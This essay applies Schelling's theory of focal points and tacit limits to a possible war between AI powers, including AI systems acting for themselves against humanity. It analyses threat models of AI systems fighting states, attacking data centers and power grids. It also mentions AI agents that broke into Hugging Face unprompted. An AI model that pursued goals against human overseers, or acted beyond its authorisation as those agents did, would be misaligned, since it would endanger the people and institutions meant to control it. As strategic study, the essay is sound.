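# Focal points and thresholds that could limit a war between AI powers

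## How enemies can limit a war without an agreement

A limited war is a war in which each side holds back weapons, targets or areas that it could use or attack. Enemies have fought such wars without a signed agreement and while barely communicating. In the best-known account of how they do this, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that some lines are so obvious that each side expects the other to stop there, and knows that the other expects the same of it. He used the term "focal point" for the option on which these expectations meet. He made the argument in the book's third chapter, with examples from the wars of the time, mainly the Korean War. The question here is whether AI powers, meaning parties to a conflict whose strength rests on AI, would also find a line at which both stop.

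War makes it hard to negotiate limits. Communication gets harder, each side worries that offering to talk will look like eagerness to quit, and one side may prefer to leave the limits open to keep the other afraid. The sides can still try tacit bargaining, in which they reach a settlement through their actions and expectations, with little or no communication. If this succeeds, it produces a limit, which is a restraint that both sides observe. A threshold is the recognizable point at which a side breaks the limit.

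### Meeting without a plan

Schelling starts with people who have no quarrel. A man loses his wife in a department store, and they never arranged where to meet. He can't work out where to go by reasoning alone, because she will go where she thinks he will go, which depends on where she thinks he thinks she will go. A place solves the problem if it stands out enough that both think of it and both trust the other to think of it. The usual word for this quality is salience.

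Schelling tried such puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample. When asked to name heads or tails, with a prize only if their partner named the same, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to meet a stranger in New York City with no place or time given, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Schelling noted that the location may have been influenced by where the respondents lived, which was around New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to Grand Central start. Which answer stands out depends on who is choosing. He remarked that ordinary people lost in a circular field might head for its center, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the center of gravity of an irregular one.

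Being unique matters as much as being conspicuous. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

Bargaining begins when two players want different things. In one game, two players each wrote down a claim on $100 without talking. If the claims added up to no more than $100, each player got his claim, and otherwise both got nothing. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another game, both players had to name the same side of a coin to win anything, but heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while tails paid A $2 and B $3. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, who settled for the smaller prize. Schelling wrote that the players did substantially better than chance. This slightly overstates the result, since pairing those A's and B's at random gives a match about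 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for tossing coins.

The even split of $100 is also weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, because people may claim $50 simply because they think it fair or dislike unequal outcomes. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) therefore separates focal points in the payoffs, such as equality, from focal points in labels, such as the word "heads". Hardly anyone prefers the word "heads" for its own sake, so a label that changes behavior is better evidence of coordination.

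### Why the river beats the roads

In the game closest to war, two commanders face each other on a map that shows a river, roads, houses and other features. Each wants as much land as he can get without a fight, and each must order his troops to a line before he knows the other's order. The armies avoid a clash only if the lines match. They fight if the lines overlap, and also if the lines leave a significant gap, because the empty ground is unstable.

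Most players drew their line along the river. A note in a scanned copy of the book gives the counts as 14 of 22 commanders on one side and 14 of 23 on the other. That would leave 17 who chose something else, but the same note puts them at 15, eight on one side and seven on the other. One of the figures must be wrong, though a majority on each side chose the river either way. The 15 who chose other lines drew 14 different ones, and 55 of the 56 ways to pair them across the two sides ended in a clash.

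There is only one river on the map, so a commander who thinks of it has nothing further to guess. There are several roads, so a commander who settles on a road still has to guess which one the other side will choose, and nothing on the map indicates which. Roads would otherwise make good boundaries, and having several to choose from might even allow a fairer division of the land.

The river also gives a retreating army somewhere to stop. Schelling compares this to a negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent. He can drop to 50 and hold firm, but if he drops to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding and will wait for more. Likewise, troops who fall back to the river can expect the enemy to believe that they will fight there. If they fall back a mile beyond it, there is no next place where anyone would expect them to stop. The advancing army also benefits, because it can push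 as far as the river without convincing its opponent that it wants everything.

Schelling saw the same pattern in the Formosa Strait, which separated the Communist-held Chinese mainland from the Nationalist-held island of Formosa (Taiwan). The water helped because it favors a defender, but Schelling added that an island is also a single unit with an unmistakable edge. If the Nationalists had given up part of the island or kept a foothold on the mainland, the line would have run across land, where moves differ only in degree and one small advance looks much like the last. An attack across the strait could not pass for a small adjustment, so anyone who saw it would know that the understanding was over.

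In a much older case, the Chinese kingdoms of Chu and Han, which had brought down the Qin dynasty and then turned on each other, signed a ceasefire in 203 BC that made the Hong Canal their boundary. *Bargaining over endowments produced by joint activity* (Xue, Sitzia and Turocy, 2021) cautiously suggests that the canal may have served as a focal point, at least for a while. Because this was a written treaty, it illustrates Schelling's further claim that obvious lines keep some of their influence even when the parties can talk.

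### How well the idea has held up

The evidence for focal points is solid when people have the same interests. Isoni and colleagues report that researchers have widely replicated Schelling's early findings since 1994, and that players find focal points easily when all matches are equally good.

The theory of focal points does less well when the players' interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Crawford and colleagues in which two players chose between options named X and Y and earned money only if they matched. When every match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, enough for a random pair to match 64 percent of the time. The experimenters then paid one player slightly more for matching on X and the other slightly more for matching on Y. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent when the difference was ten cents, and was 46 and 47 percent with larger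 differences, all below the 50 percent expected if players chose at random.

That result counts against the hope that a salient line will hold even when it favors the enemy. It does not carry over directly to the commanders, because players with only two options match fairly often by choosing at random, while commanders choosing at random among the countless lines on a map would almost never match. Other experiments point the other way. In a similar game from 1993, also in the survey by Isoni and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues found that pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19 percent of cases when both players moved together, and in 62 percent when the first player moved earlier but the second could not see the choice. The order of moves made one player stand out, and the other often gave way.

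The parties' history also matters. Xue and colleagues had pairs of people divide up discs on a grid by claiming them at the same moment, and neither person got anything if both claimed the same disc. The layout suggested a natural division. Pairs that had first worked together, taking turns to plot a short route across a map, agreed more often than other pairs. They claimed no less in value, but made fewer claims on discs that the layout assigned to the other player. Chu and Han had fought a conquest together before they fell out, but many enemies have no history of cooperation.

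### Two conclusions and a warning

The first of Schelling's two conclusions is that a tacit limit must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. Both sides can recognize "no ground troops", but "only a few ground troops" leaves each to guess how many the other means. His example is American help for the French in Indochina, which was limited to equipment. He thought the United States could have sent aircraft as well and still made it clear that it was stopping at air power, but could not have sent some soldiers and conveyed a believable limit on their number. The refusal to use poison gas in the Second World War, and nuclear weapons since 1945, is also all-or-nothing.

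Korea's geography offered several obvious boundaries. The sea lay on three sides, a river marked most of the northern border, and the thirty-eighth parallel already stood out as a dividing line. The main alternative to the parallel was the peninsula's narrow waist. Schelling thought it was a strong candidate for a stopping line because an army could advance or retreat to it without signaling that it meant to keep going.

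The second conclusion is that when the sides cannot talk, the situation determines much of the outcome. The only line that each side can expect the other to accept may be unfair to one of them, or a needless nuisance to both. The river may leave one commander with the better land. Both commanders can see this, but the disadvantaged one has no way to propose a fairer line and be sure that the other will adopt it at the same moment, so he must accept the river or risk a battle.

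Real situations also have more details than a simple map. In one of Schelling's games, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking, and most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an even split instead, because the extra facts drew attention away from the income figures. A war offers many more facts, and a side that dislikes the obvious line has a reason to introduce more.

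Retaliation can also blur a limit. A local attack implies a geographic boundary, and retaliating in the same place preserves it. If the victim strikes back elsewhere or by other means, the attacker has to work out the new limits before replying, and may not manage it in time. A limit is therefore easier to recognize when the victim retaliates in kind, doing the same sort of thing the attacker did. But as Schelling noted, the victim sometimes cannot accept the boundary implied by the first attack.

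He warned that his analysis helps people find the likely terms of a tacit agreement but gives no new reason to think that they will reach one. He wrote that the record of Korea and of gas was more persuasive than all his theory in showing that limited war is possible at all. The same caution applies to AI powers. A line that is clear and easy to describe is a candidate for a limit, but those qualities are little evidence that anyone will respect it.

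### When restraint pays

A small game shows what a focal point can do. Sides A and B each choose whether to hold back or fight without limits before seeing the other's choice. The payoffs come from the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who writes about war between AI systems and humanity. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B fights without limits |
|---|---|---|
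| **A holds back** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **A fights without limits** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Limited war is the best outcome for both. Even so, holding back is dangerous, since a side that does it alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. Then A can expect:

- from holding back: 0.4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 0.4*p*
- from fighting without limits: 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.2*p*

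Holding back does at least as well as fighting without limits when 0.4*p* ≥ 0.1 + 0.2*p*, which means *p* ≥ 0.5. At *p* = 0.5, each choice is worth 0.2. If *p* is higher, A should hold back. If it is lower, A should fight without limits, even though A would much prefer the limited war. The same calculation applies to B.

The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Both sides show restraint if they expect it from each other, and they fight a total war if they expect that instead. Neither can escape total war by holding back alone. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) analyzes a game of the same shape, known as a stag hunt, in which two people can each be friendly or aggressive. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 40 and the victim gets nothing. The tipping point in that game is two thirds instead of one half.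 Myerson argues that anything in the surroundings or shared history that draws attention to one of the stable outcomes can lead people to expect it, and so to choose it for selfish reasons.

The 50 percent tipping point depends on these payoffs. If attacking a restrained enemy had a payoff of 0.35 instead of 0.3, the tipping point would rise to two thirds. If the payoff were more than 0.4, fighting without limits would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Myerson compares the two games in his notes on Schelling and concludes that nobody can trust a suggestion of friendship in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An obvious line can help enemies in the first kind of game, but on its own it does nothing for enemies in a prisoner's dilemma.

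In the first kind, a focal point changes *p* and leaves the payoffs the same. In a real war, there are many ways to hold back. Suppose both sides want a limited war and each is certain of the other's good will, but three possible limits look equally natural. Suppose also that if they pick different limits, each will take the other's conduct for an attack without limits. The chance that they pick the same one is one in three. Because that is below 50 percent, both fight without limits even though both want a limited war.

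If one of the three lines stands out, so that each side thinks the other has a 60 percent chance of choosing it, holding back at that line becomes the better choice. The commanders in Schelling's river game would have met this condition, since a player on either side had a somewhat better than 60 percent chance of facing an opponent at the river. The assumption that any mismatch means total war is harsh, because a side might notice an honest misunderstanding and adjust. But Schelling doubted that enemies could count on this, and thought a failure on the first try might spoil the chance of any limit at all.

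A side can try to raise the estimate before a war begins, without the other's help. In one of Schelling's experiments, two players had to pick the same letter out of five, for prizes that differed between them, and one player proposed the letter R just before the organizer cut off communication. Five of the 8 players who had made the proposal chose R, as did 8 of the 9 who had only heard it. No other letter stood out. A government does something similar when it names a line in public. Its enemy may reject the proposal, but the rejection shows that the enemy heard it, and unless the enemy proposes another line, the first is still the only one anybody has mentioned.

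Schelling also recommended settling in advance who would carry messages in a war, and through which channels, because twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could wreck a limit that both sides wanted. But he saw that a government might refuse, because preparing to limit a war can make starting one less frightening. The United States would be more willing to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it believed that the exchange could stay limited. The Soviet Union could therefore gain from refusing to discuss limits, which would keep American leaders afraid of escalation.

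### Three kinds of AI power, four possible lines

This account depends on what stands out to whoever makes the choice, and "AI power" covers three kinds of decision-makers. The first is a state whose armed forces and economy depend on AI but whose human leaders still decide what to attack. The second is a faction whose people have interests in the outcome but let AI systems make the decisions, including guessing where the enemy will stop. The third is a group of AI systems acting for themselves, not for any human. Schelling's respondents resemble only the human leaders in the first case, and even those respondents coordinated on Grand Central partly because of where they lived.

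Four lines are plausible candidates for a war between such powers:

- **Digital against physical attack.** Each side attacks through computer networks but does not use explosives, projectiles or other direct force.
- **Machines against people.** Each side destroys the other's equipment and spares human lives.
- **Borders.** Each side keeps its forces from crossing a boundary that both recognize.
- **No first strike on data centers.** Neither side is the first to attack the buildings that house the other's compute, the chips on which its AI systems train and run.

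## The case that obvious lines will hold

The hopeful view rests mostly on history. Enemies who loathed each other have stopped at obvious lines, so AI powers might do the same. Schelling made this case at length in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts. He argued that enemies in a limited war bargain over both the outcome and the way they fight. Business firms reach the second kind of bargain when they compete through advertising but not on price, as do street gangs that fight with fists and stones but not knives.

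Because the bargaining is tacit, the offers have to be simple. Negotiators with enough time could draw a line across Korea in any shape they liked, but an army that can propose a line only by stopping at it needs one the enemy already knows. Schelling's example is a line of latitude, which is arbitrary but appears on everybody's map. The sides therefore recognize thresholds more than they invent them. Richard Smoke's *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) similarly treats escalation as the crossing of salient limits.

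### Restraint without good will

Soldiers have often let enemies surrender, respected white flags and spared ambulances. Schelling noticed that this restraint is conditional, since armies that killed surrendering enemies usually expected the same treatment. One reason is that an army can trade live prisoners for its own captured men, or treat them well only as long as the enemy does the same.

Before the Second World War, Germany, Britain and other countries had adopted a code developed by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It covered the treatment of prisoners, how to declare a city open and even the marking of hospital roofs. Schelling thought the warring countries kept to it remarkably well, given that some of their leaders were war criminals who would have been only slightly embarrassed by a charge of breaking the Geneva rules. *Arms and Influence* attributes their compliance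 to self-interest, since each government wanted the other side to keep the rules too.

This fits the war in western Europe much better than the war in the east, where around three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. Nazi racial policy was a large part of the reason. But many of the prisoners died in the first winter, after a summer in which Germany had expected a quick victory and had taken far more prisoners than it lost. Because Germany had little reason to fear retaliation against its own captured soldiers, it had little selfish reason to feed Soviet prisoners.

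If murderous governments kept some rules out of self-interest, a group of AI systems acting for itself might keep them too, even if it shared no human morality. For that to happen, it would need something to lose and an enemy able to take it away. Schelling was writing about wars in which each side still fears the force that the other is holding back, not wars that stay small because one side has scruples or doesn't care much. In Korea, for example, the United States did not use nuclear weapons, and its enemies left American bases in Japan alone. Once a side has used everything it has, its enemy has much less reason for restraint.

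### Gas and nuclear weapons

The European powers that fought the Second World War had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The protocol gave them a rule they could keep if they chose, and each side knew that the other could retaliate with gas if it broke the rule. Schelling thought this, rather than the signatures, explained why they refrained from using gas.

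"No gas" was a rule that left neither side guessing about its terms. The armies could instead have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defense, only in shells or only after a warning. A partial rule like these might have been more sensible or fairer, but each government would have had to guess which one the enemy had in mind.

The rule did not hold in China, where Japanese forces used poison gas against an army that had almost no means of replying with gas. This exception supports Schelling's view that reciprocity, not just the obviousness of the line, kept gas out of the fighting in Europe.

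He made the same argument about nuclear weapons. If a government may use ten, its enemy will ask why it should not use eleven. If it may hit airfields, bridges look just as reasonable. Even a rule that allowed one bomb on one unique target would be hard to keep, because somebody would soon find a second target almost as compelling.

Nobody would expect two enemies to observe a limit on the size of ordinary bombs, whether it was one ton or ten. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large conventional raid, and some strategists have called the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons sentimental. Schelling replied that everybody knows the difference anyway, and that even those strategists would catch their breath when the first nuclear bomb was used in war.

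Leaders hesitate to use the first nuclear weapon because they believe that war becomes far more dangerous afterward, and that the enemy thinks so too. The same belief makes a breach worse, because both sides will then expect rapid escalation and may cause it by preparing for it. They would also need a new place to stop, and they may not find one, since every remaining limit would be a matter of the number, size or target of the weapons used.

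The line against using nuclear weapons has also grown stronger the longer it has gone uncrossed. *Arms and Influence* argues that if American leaders had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, they had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, because that would have made the weapons ordinary. By holding back, the United States helped make them special, and in 1964 President Johnson could cite nineteen years without nuclear attack as a reason for caution. Schelling wrote the appendix on nuclear weapons in his 1960 book on the premise that nobody had used one since Nagasaki. His preface to Harvard's 1980 reissue gave thanks that the premise was still true, and it remains true 81 years after Nagasaki.

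Precedent can also work against a limit. If states use a weapon casually from the start, it never gains the special status that would discourage its use. Limits on a war between AI powers may therefore depend heavily on what those powers do to each other in peacetime and in their first small clashes.

### Cities and merchant ships

Armies did not use gas on the battlefields of Europe in World War II, but two other limits collapsed. On September 1, 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but Britain and Germany kept to a partial limit with each other into 1940.

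The line against bombing cities gave way in stages. In May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, the British government authorized attacks on industrial targets in the Ruhr. On the night of August 24, German crews bombed central London, probably because they had lost their way. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany had begun its main air attack on London. By 1942, British bombers were openly trying to break the morale of German civilians.

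In the Second World War, "military targets only" was an unclear limit in practice, because arms factories stood among workers' houses and crews flying at night often missed by miles. The people being bombed could not tell whether their homes had been hit by mistake or on purpose. Each government could also widen its list of targets a little at a time and describe every addition as military. After the fall of France, Britain had few other ways to strike Germany, so keeping the limit would have put it at a serious disadvantage.

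The rule for submarines was more precise. A 1936 protocol, which Germany joined, required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking the ship, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and against orders, and Germany denied sinking it. Over the next months, Germany removed the protection from one type of ship and one area of sea after another, citing Britain's decision to arm its merchant ships. By August 1940, German submarines could sink almost any ship near Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

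So a signed rule was not enough. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning exposed itself to gunfire and ramming, and the exception for ships that resisted applied to more ships as more of them carried guns. The rule also favored Britain, which depended on imports, while Germany had few merchant ships left on the oceans for British submarines to threaten.

### Five tests for a line

These cases suggest five tests for any proposed limit:

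1. The line differs in kind from the alternatives. This is Schelling's first conclusion in *The Strategy of Conflict*.
2. Both sides can see when someone crosses it. *Arms and Influence* calls for restraints that both sides can recognize, and for ways to tell a new initiative from more of the same activity.
3. The victim can answer in kind. Schelling thought that only the fear of retaliation in kind enforced the rule on gas.
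4. Small steps do not easily wear it down. Schelling's question about the eleventh bomb makes the point, and the political scientist Dan Altman has studied the related problem of gaps in red lines.
5. Both sides gain by keeping it. This comes from Schelling's explanation of why governments followed the Geneva rules.

The four historical limits do very differently on them.

| | No gas | No nuclear weapons | No bombing of civilians | No sinking of merchant ships without warning |
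|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Differs in kind** | Yes | Yes | No, because factories and homes stood together | Partly, because the rule had exceptions |
| **Both see a crossing** | Yes | Yes | They saw the damage but not the intent | Often, though the attacker could deny it |
| **Answer in kind** | Yes in Europe, hardly in China | Not in 1945, yes between nuclear powers | Yes | Hardly, for Britain against Germany |
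| **Resists small steps** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Both gain** | Yes in Europe | Yes between nuclear powers | Doubtful for Britain after mid-1940 | No |

The tests were drawn from these four cases, so they were bound to fit them. Gas also had practical drawbacks. Soldiers carried masks, the wind could blow the gas back, and generals who saw little use for it lost little by not using it. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of a clear line from that of the weapon's drawbacks.

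The tests are not equally important either. A line that fails the fifth test is close to hopeless, however clear it is. In the payoff game taken from Goldstein, no line could help once attacking a restrained enemy had a higher payoff than mutual restraint. The gain from restraint also has to last as the fighting changes. China entered the Korean War although the United States had broken no obvious rule toward it. Schelling thought that China acted mainly to prevent an American conquest of all Korea. He also expected that a side doing badly might attack nominally military targets in order to hurt civilians.

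Retaliating in kind is useful because it shows the enemy what the retaliation is for. Schelling compared it to the farm practice of tying a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it. Governments do the same when they respond to travel restrictions on their diplomats by restricting the other side's diplomats rather than its fishing rights. But a victim sometimes deliberately breaks the pattern. When Syrian artillery, which had often shelled Israeli military outposts, fired on civilians in 1964, Israel replied with aircraft instead of its usual ground fire. Schelling had heard that Israeli leaders wanted to match one break in routine with another and accepted the risk of a wider war.

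The third test is harder to pass when the two sides are very different. North Vietnam could not bomb the United States in return for American bombing in 1965, and Schelling admitted that the campaign showed nothing about how such a war would go if both sides could bomb each other. Two states led by humans and dependent on AI would have similar things to threaten. A state and a group of AI systems acting on its own behalf might not, because the AI systems would have no cities or families, and the state might be able to live without the computers that the AI systems need to exist.

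### What enemies can prepare beforehand

Some of what makes a line hold has to be in place before the war. Ready-made rules are the easiest preparation. Schelling compared them to standard contracts for marriage or real estate, which leave less to haggle over. He described a convention that the United States had never joined and so did not have to follow. But if it wanted a quick understanding with its enemies, it had to accept the convention as written or go without an understanding.

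The enemy must also still have someone who can agree to stop fighting. In 1847, General Winfield Scott held his army outside Mexico City, partly because he feared an advance would scatter the officials he hoped to make peace with. In 1945, the United States wanted a Japanese government that could still order soldiers on distant islands to surrender. An AI power that wrecks its enemy's networks may cut off the only people or systems able to stop the fighting. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on backup channels and not attacking them during a war.

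Those channels are of little use if the war moves too fast for people to use them. Schelling thought that people despaired of limits in nuclear war mainly because of its speed. If a war destroyed one city a week, or even one an hour, he wrote, leaders would keep looking for a way to end it, and none would turn the dial to "automatic" and let the war run its course. A faction that lets AI systems decide has partly done this. Its people could keep the power to interrupt the war, but they would have to arrange this in advance and let the enemy know whom to call.

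A mediator can help even if the two sides refuse to speak to each other. A mediator who suggests the same line to both gives each a reason to think the other has that line in mind, much as the proposed letter R did in Schelling's experiment. Each side must also know that the other has heard the suggestion.

A government can also name a limit publicly without a mediator, as Johnson did in August 1964. He said on television that American forces were striking back after an attack in the Tonkin Gulf. He called the response "limited and fitting" and said that the United States sought no wider war. Americans approved, but *Arms and Influence* treats North Vietnam as the most important audience because it had the next move.

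The example is less reassuring now than when Schelling used it. By the following spring, American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam in a sustained campaign, so the announced limit lasted less than a year. Historians have also largely concluded that the second reported North Vietnamese attack, which prompted the strikes, never happened. The strikes were therefore a carefully measured response to something North Vietnam had not done, and a clear announcement cannot make up for a mistake about who crossed the line.

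### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun one such preparation. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two differ little, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," instead of "AI." They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

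Officials have described the AI channel mainly as a way to handle accidents and outsiders. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in September of runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong outlet 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Agents built on OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, without anyone ordering the attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. The lost bombers over London raised the same problem, and a working channel would at least let a government explain itself before the victim responded.

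Neither side has publicly settled what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In China, 玉渊谭天's commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* raises similar issues, including which events governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if they fail to do so. A loose definition would hurt the channel most in a crisis, when a government that wanted to stay silent could decide the event did not qualify.

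Progress since September has been slow. On November 10, Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue and for a direct channel, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was operational. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Officials then set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

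The Shenzhen meeting did produce something closer to a limit on war. Bessent said on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's public remarks were more general. He called for AI always to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military operations.

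This rule does badly on the tests as a line between enemies. "Major" is a matter of degree, and a missile launched on a machine's decision looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer. Small steps could also weaken the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. A human would still be involved, but the enemy could not tell how little that person had decided.

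## The case that AI powers will lack shared lines

The rule against gas held in Europe between enemies with similar armies and similar populations to protect. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems and humanity would not be similar in this way, so a war between them would lack many of the lines that have limited human wars. He calls this problem "missing focal points".

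He is writing about a war between humanity and AI systems acting for themselves, not a war between states that use AI. These AI systems have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate an opponent's decisions, and have roughly as much power as people do. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little danger, and vastly stronger ones because they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The AI side could be a single agent, a swarm of copies or something like a government, and the war could be a civil war.

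Goldstein uses the lack of focal points to explain why a war between AI powers would escalate even if both sides wanted to keep it limited. This lack does not explain why the war would start.

### Each side spares what it wants spared

Goldstein builds his argument on Schelling's question of whether the victim can answer in kind. One of his examples is a 1962 speech by Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, who said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and not its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. The offer made sense because both countries had cities that the other could strike.

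An AI system might have no equivalent of civilians or farmland to protect. If AI systems are general-purpose, any of them could join the fighting, so there may be no civilian AI for humans to spare in return for the safety of human civilians. Armies have often avoided burning farms and homes partly because they had farms and homes of their own, but an AI system may have no such territory. It could also be immune to biological weapons, and Goldstein doubts that nuclear weapons would stand out to it as a special danger.

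Geography is another obstacle. Data centers may be in cities, so humans might be unable to attack the AI side without killing many people. Distance protects human states from each other because an army gets weaker the farther it is from home, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI systems.

He concludes that tit for tat, treating others as they have treated you, would be of little use, and that the war "may move inescapably towards total war".

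The history of gas warfare supports this case. Japan used gas in China when it had little reason to fear retaliation in kind. An AI system immune to disease would have even less reason to fear retaliation with biological weapons, and it would gain nothing for itself from a ban on them.

His point about nuclear weapons is weaker. One nuclear bomb could destroy a data center and much of the electrical grid it depends on. An AI system spread over millions of small computers might fear this less, but one that relied on a few dozen large sites would have good reason to see nuclear weapons as different from other weapons.

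The location of data centers could also encourage restraint. If an AI system runs on computers in the middle of Chicago, it cannot destroy Chicago without losing them. The people there would be safer as long as the system needed those computers, but it could move its work elsewhere.

### Having something to lose is not enough

Symmetry helps enemies in two ways that Goldstein does not clearly separate. It gives each side a reason for restraint, because each has something the other could destroy. It also shows each side how to respond. If the enemy bombs a city, the matching reply is to bomb a city, and everyone can recognize it as a reply.

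Enemies can sometimes limit a war with only a reason for restraint. In the Korean War, the United States used no atomic bombs and its enemies attacked no American bases in Japan, so nobody had to decide how many bases equaled one bomb. A state and an AI system could do something similar if each had one thing that the other could leave alone entirely.

Limiting a war gets harder once one side crosses a line. Suppose an AI system destroys a power station that serves a million people, and the state wants to punish it without starting a total war. The state has to choose a target, and the AI system has to recognize the attack as retaliation and not as a new offensive. Similar societies have some rough guidance about what counts as an equal response, but a state and an AI system would have much less.

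So Goldstein's argument is stronger as a claim about retaliation than as a claim that no limit is possible. Retaliation still matters because accidents and small violations happen in wars, and a limit may not survive the first one if there is no recognizable way to reply to it.

### Three pairings of AI powers

How far the argument applies to AI powers in general depends on who is fighting. The table shows, for each of the four candidate lines, whether each side could respond in kind if the other crossed it.

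| | Two human-led states | Two AI systems without populations | A state against an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital against physical attack** | Yes | Yes, if both have physical weapons | Possibly, but the harm would be very different |
| **Machines against people** | Yes | No, because neither has people to lose | No, because only the state has people to lose |
| **Borders** | Yes | Only if their computers are in separate areas | No, unless the AI system holds territory |
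| **No first strike on data centers** | Yes, if both have important ones | Yes | Partly, because the AI system may need them to exist |

Goldstein's argument is weak when applied to two human-led states. Both have citizens, cities, borders and power grids, and AI takes none of these away. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit nuclear deterrence with keeping the Cold War superpowers out of total war, since each could expect destruction if it attacked the other. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, will upset this arrangement between the United States and China. That would be a serious problem, but it would not be caused by a lack of matching features on which the two states could base limits.

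States can still be unequal. One may have ten times as many data centers as the other, or keep many of its own in a neutral country. A faction that lets AI systems make its decisions would be in much the same position as a state, since its people also have homes and lives to lose. But its AI systems might not identify the same lines that people would.

Two AI systems without populations could be very similar to each other, even though both would be unlike humans. Each might depend on chips, electricity and a few factories that make replacements. If one destroyed a data center, the other could destroy one too. Goldstein's argument therefore gives no special reason to expect total war between them.

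Any limits that AI powers settled on might not protect people. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University, describes a fictional war in 2030 that starts when the United States gives an AGI full control of its defenses. Within twelve hours, a Chinese AGI judges that a threat is almost certain and attacks. The two systems destroy each other, and within hours nearly all advanced technology stops working, which returns humanity to seventeenth-century conditions. The story is not evidence of how a real war would go, but it shows how people could lose nearly everything in a war that was not aimed at them. Even if the two systems had agreed to spare each other's data centers, they would have had no obvious reason to spare water supplies or hospitals.

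Goldstein's own case, a state against an AI system acting for itself, is the hardest. No entry in that column of the table is a plain yes. Even when both sides can make the same move, it may mean something different to each. A purely digital attack could disrupt a state's banking for several days, but it could destroy an AI system entirely. The AI system would then have little reason to regard digital war as milder than physical war.

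### What an AI system could lose

Published replies to this part of Goldstein's paper are hard to find. The natural reply is that an AI system would have plenty to lose, even without cities or children. It would need compute and electricity, would want to keep stored copies of itself, and might depend on people who maintain its equipment or act for it. A state could threaten all of these.

Compute is the easiest asset to compare because both sides probably have it and can count it. But the same amount would not be equally valuable to each side. A state that lost half its data centers would be poorer and militarily weaker, but its people could still grow food and its leaders could still make decisions. An AI system that lost half its compute might have to run half as many copies of itself, or run them more slowly. The AI system may also rent computers from companies inside the enemy state,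 so both sides would be unsure whose property a strike had destroyed.

Electricity might be a better basis for restraint because the two sides may share a grid, which neither could then shut down without hurting itself. This restraint would last only while both sides depended on the grid. An AI system that built its own power stations could attack the public grid without cutting off its own power, and the state might treat building the stations as preparation for war.

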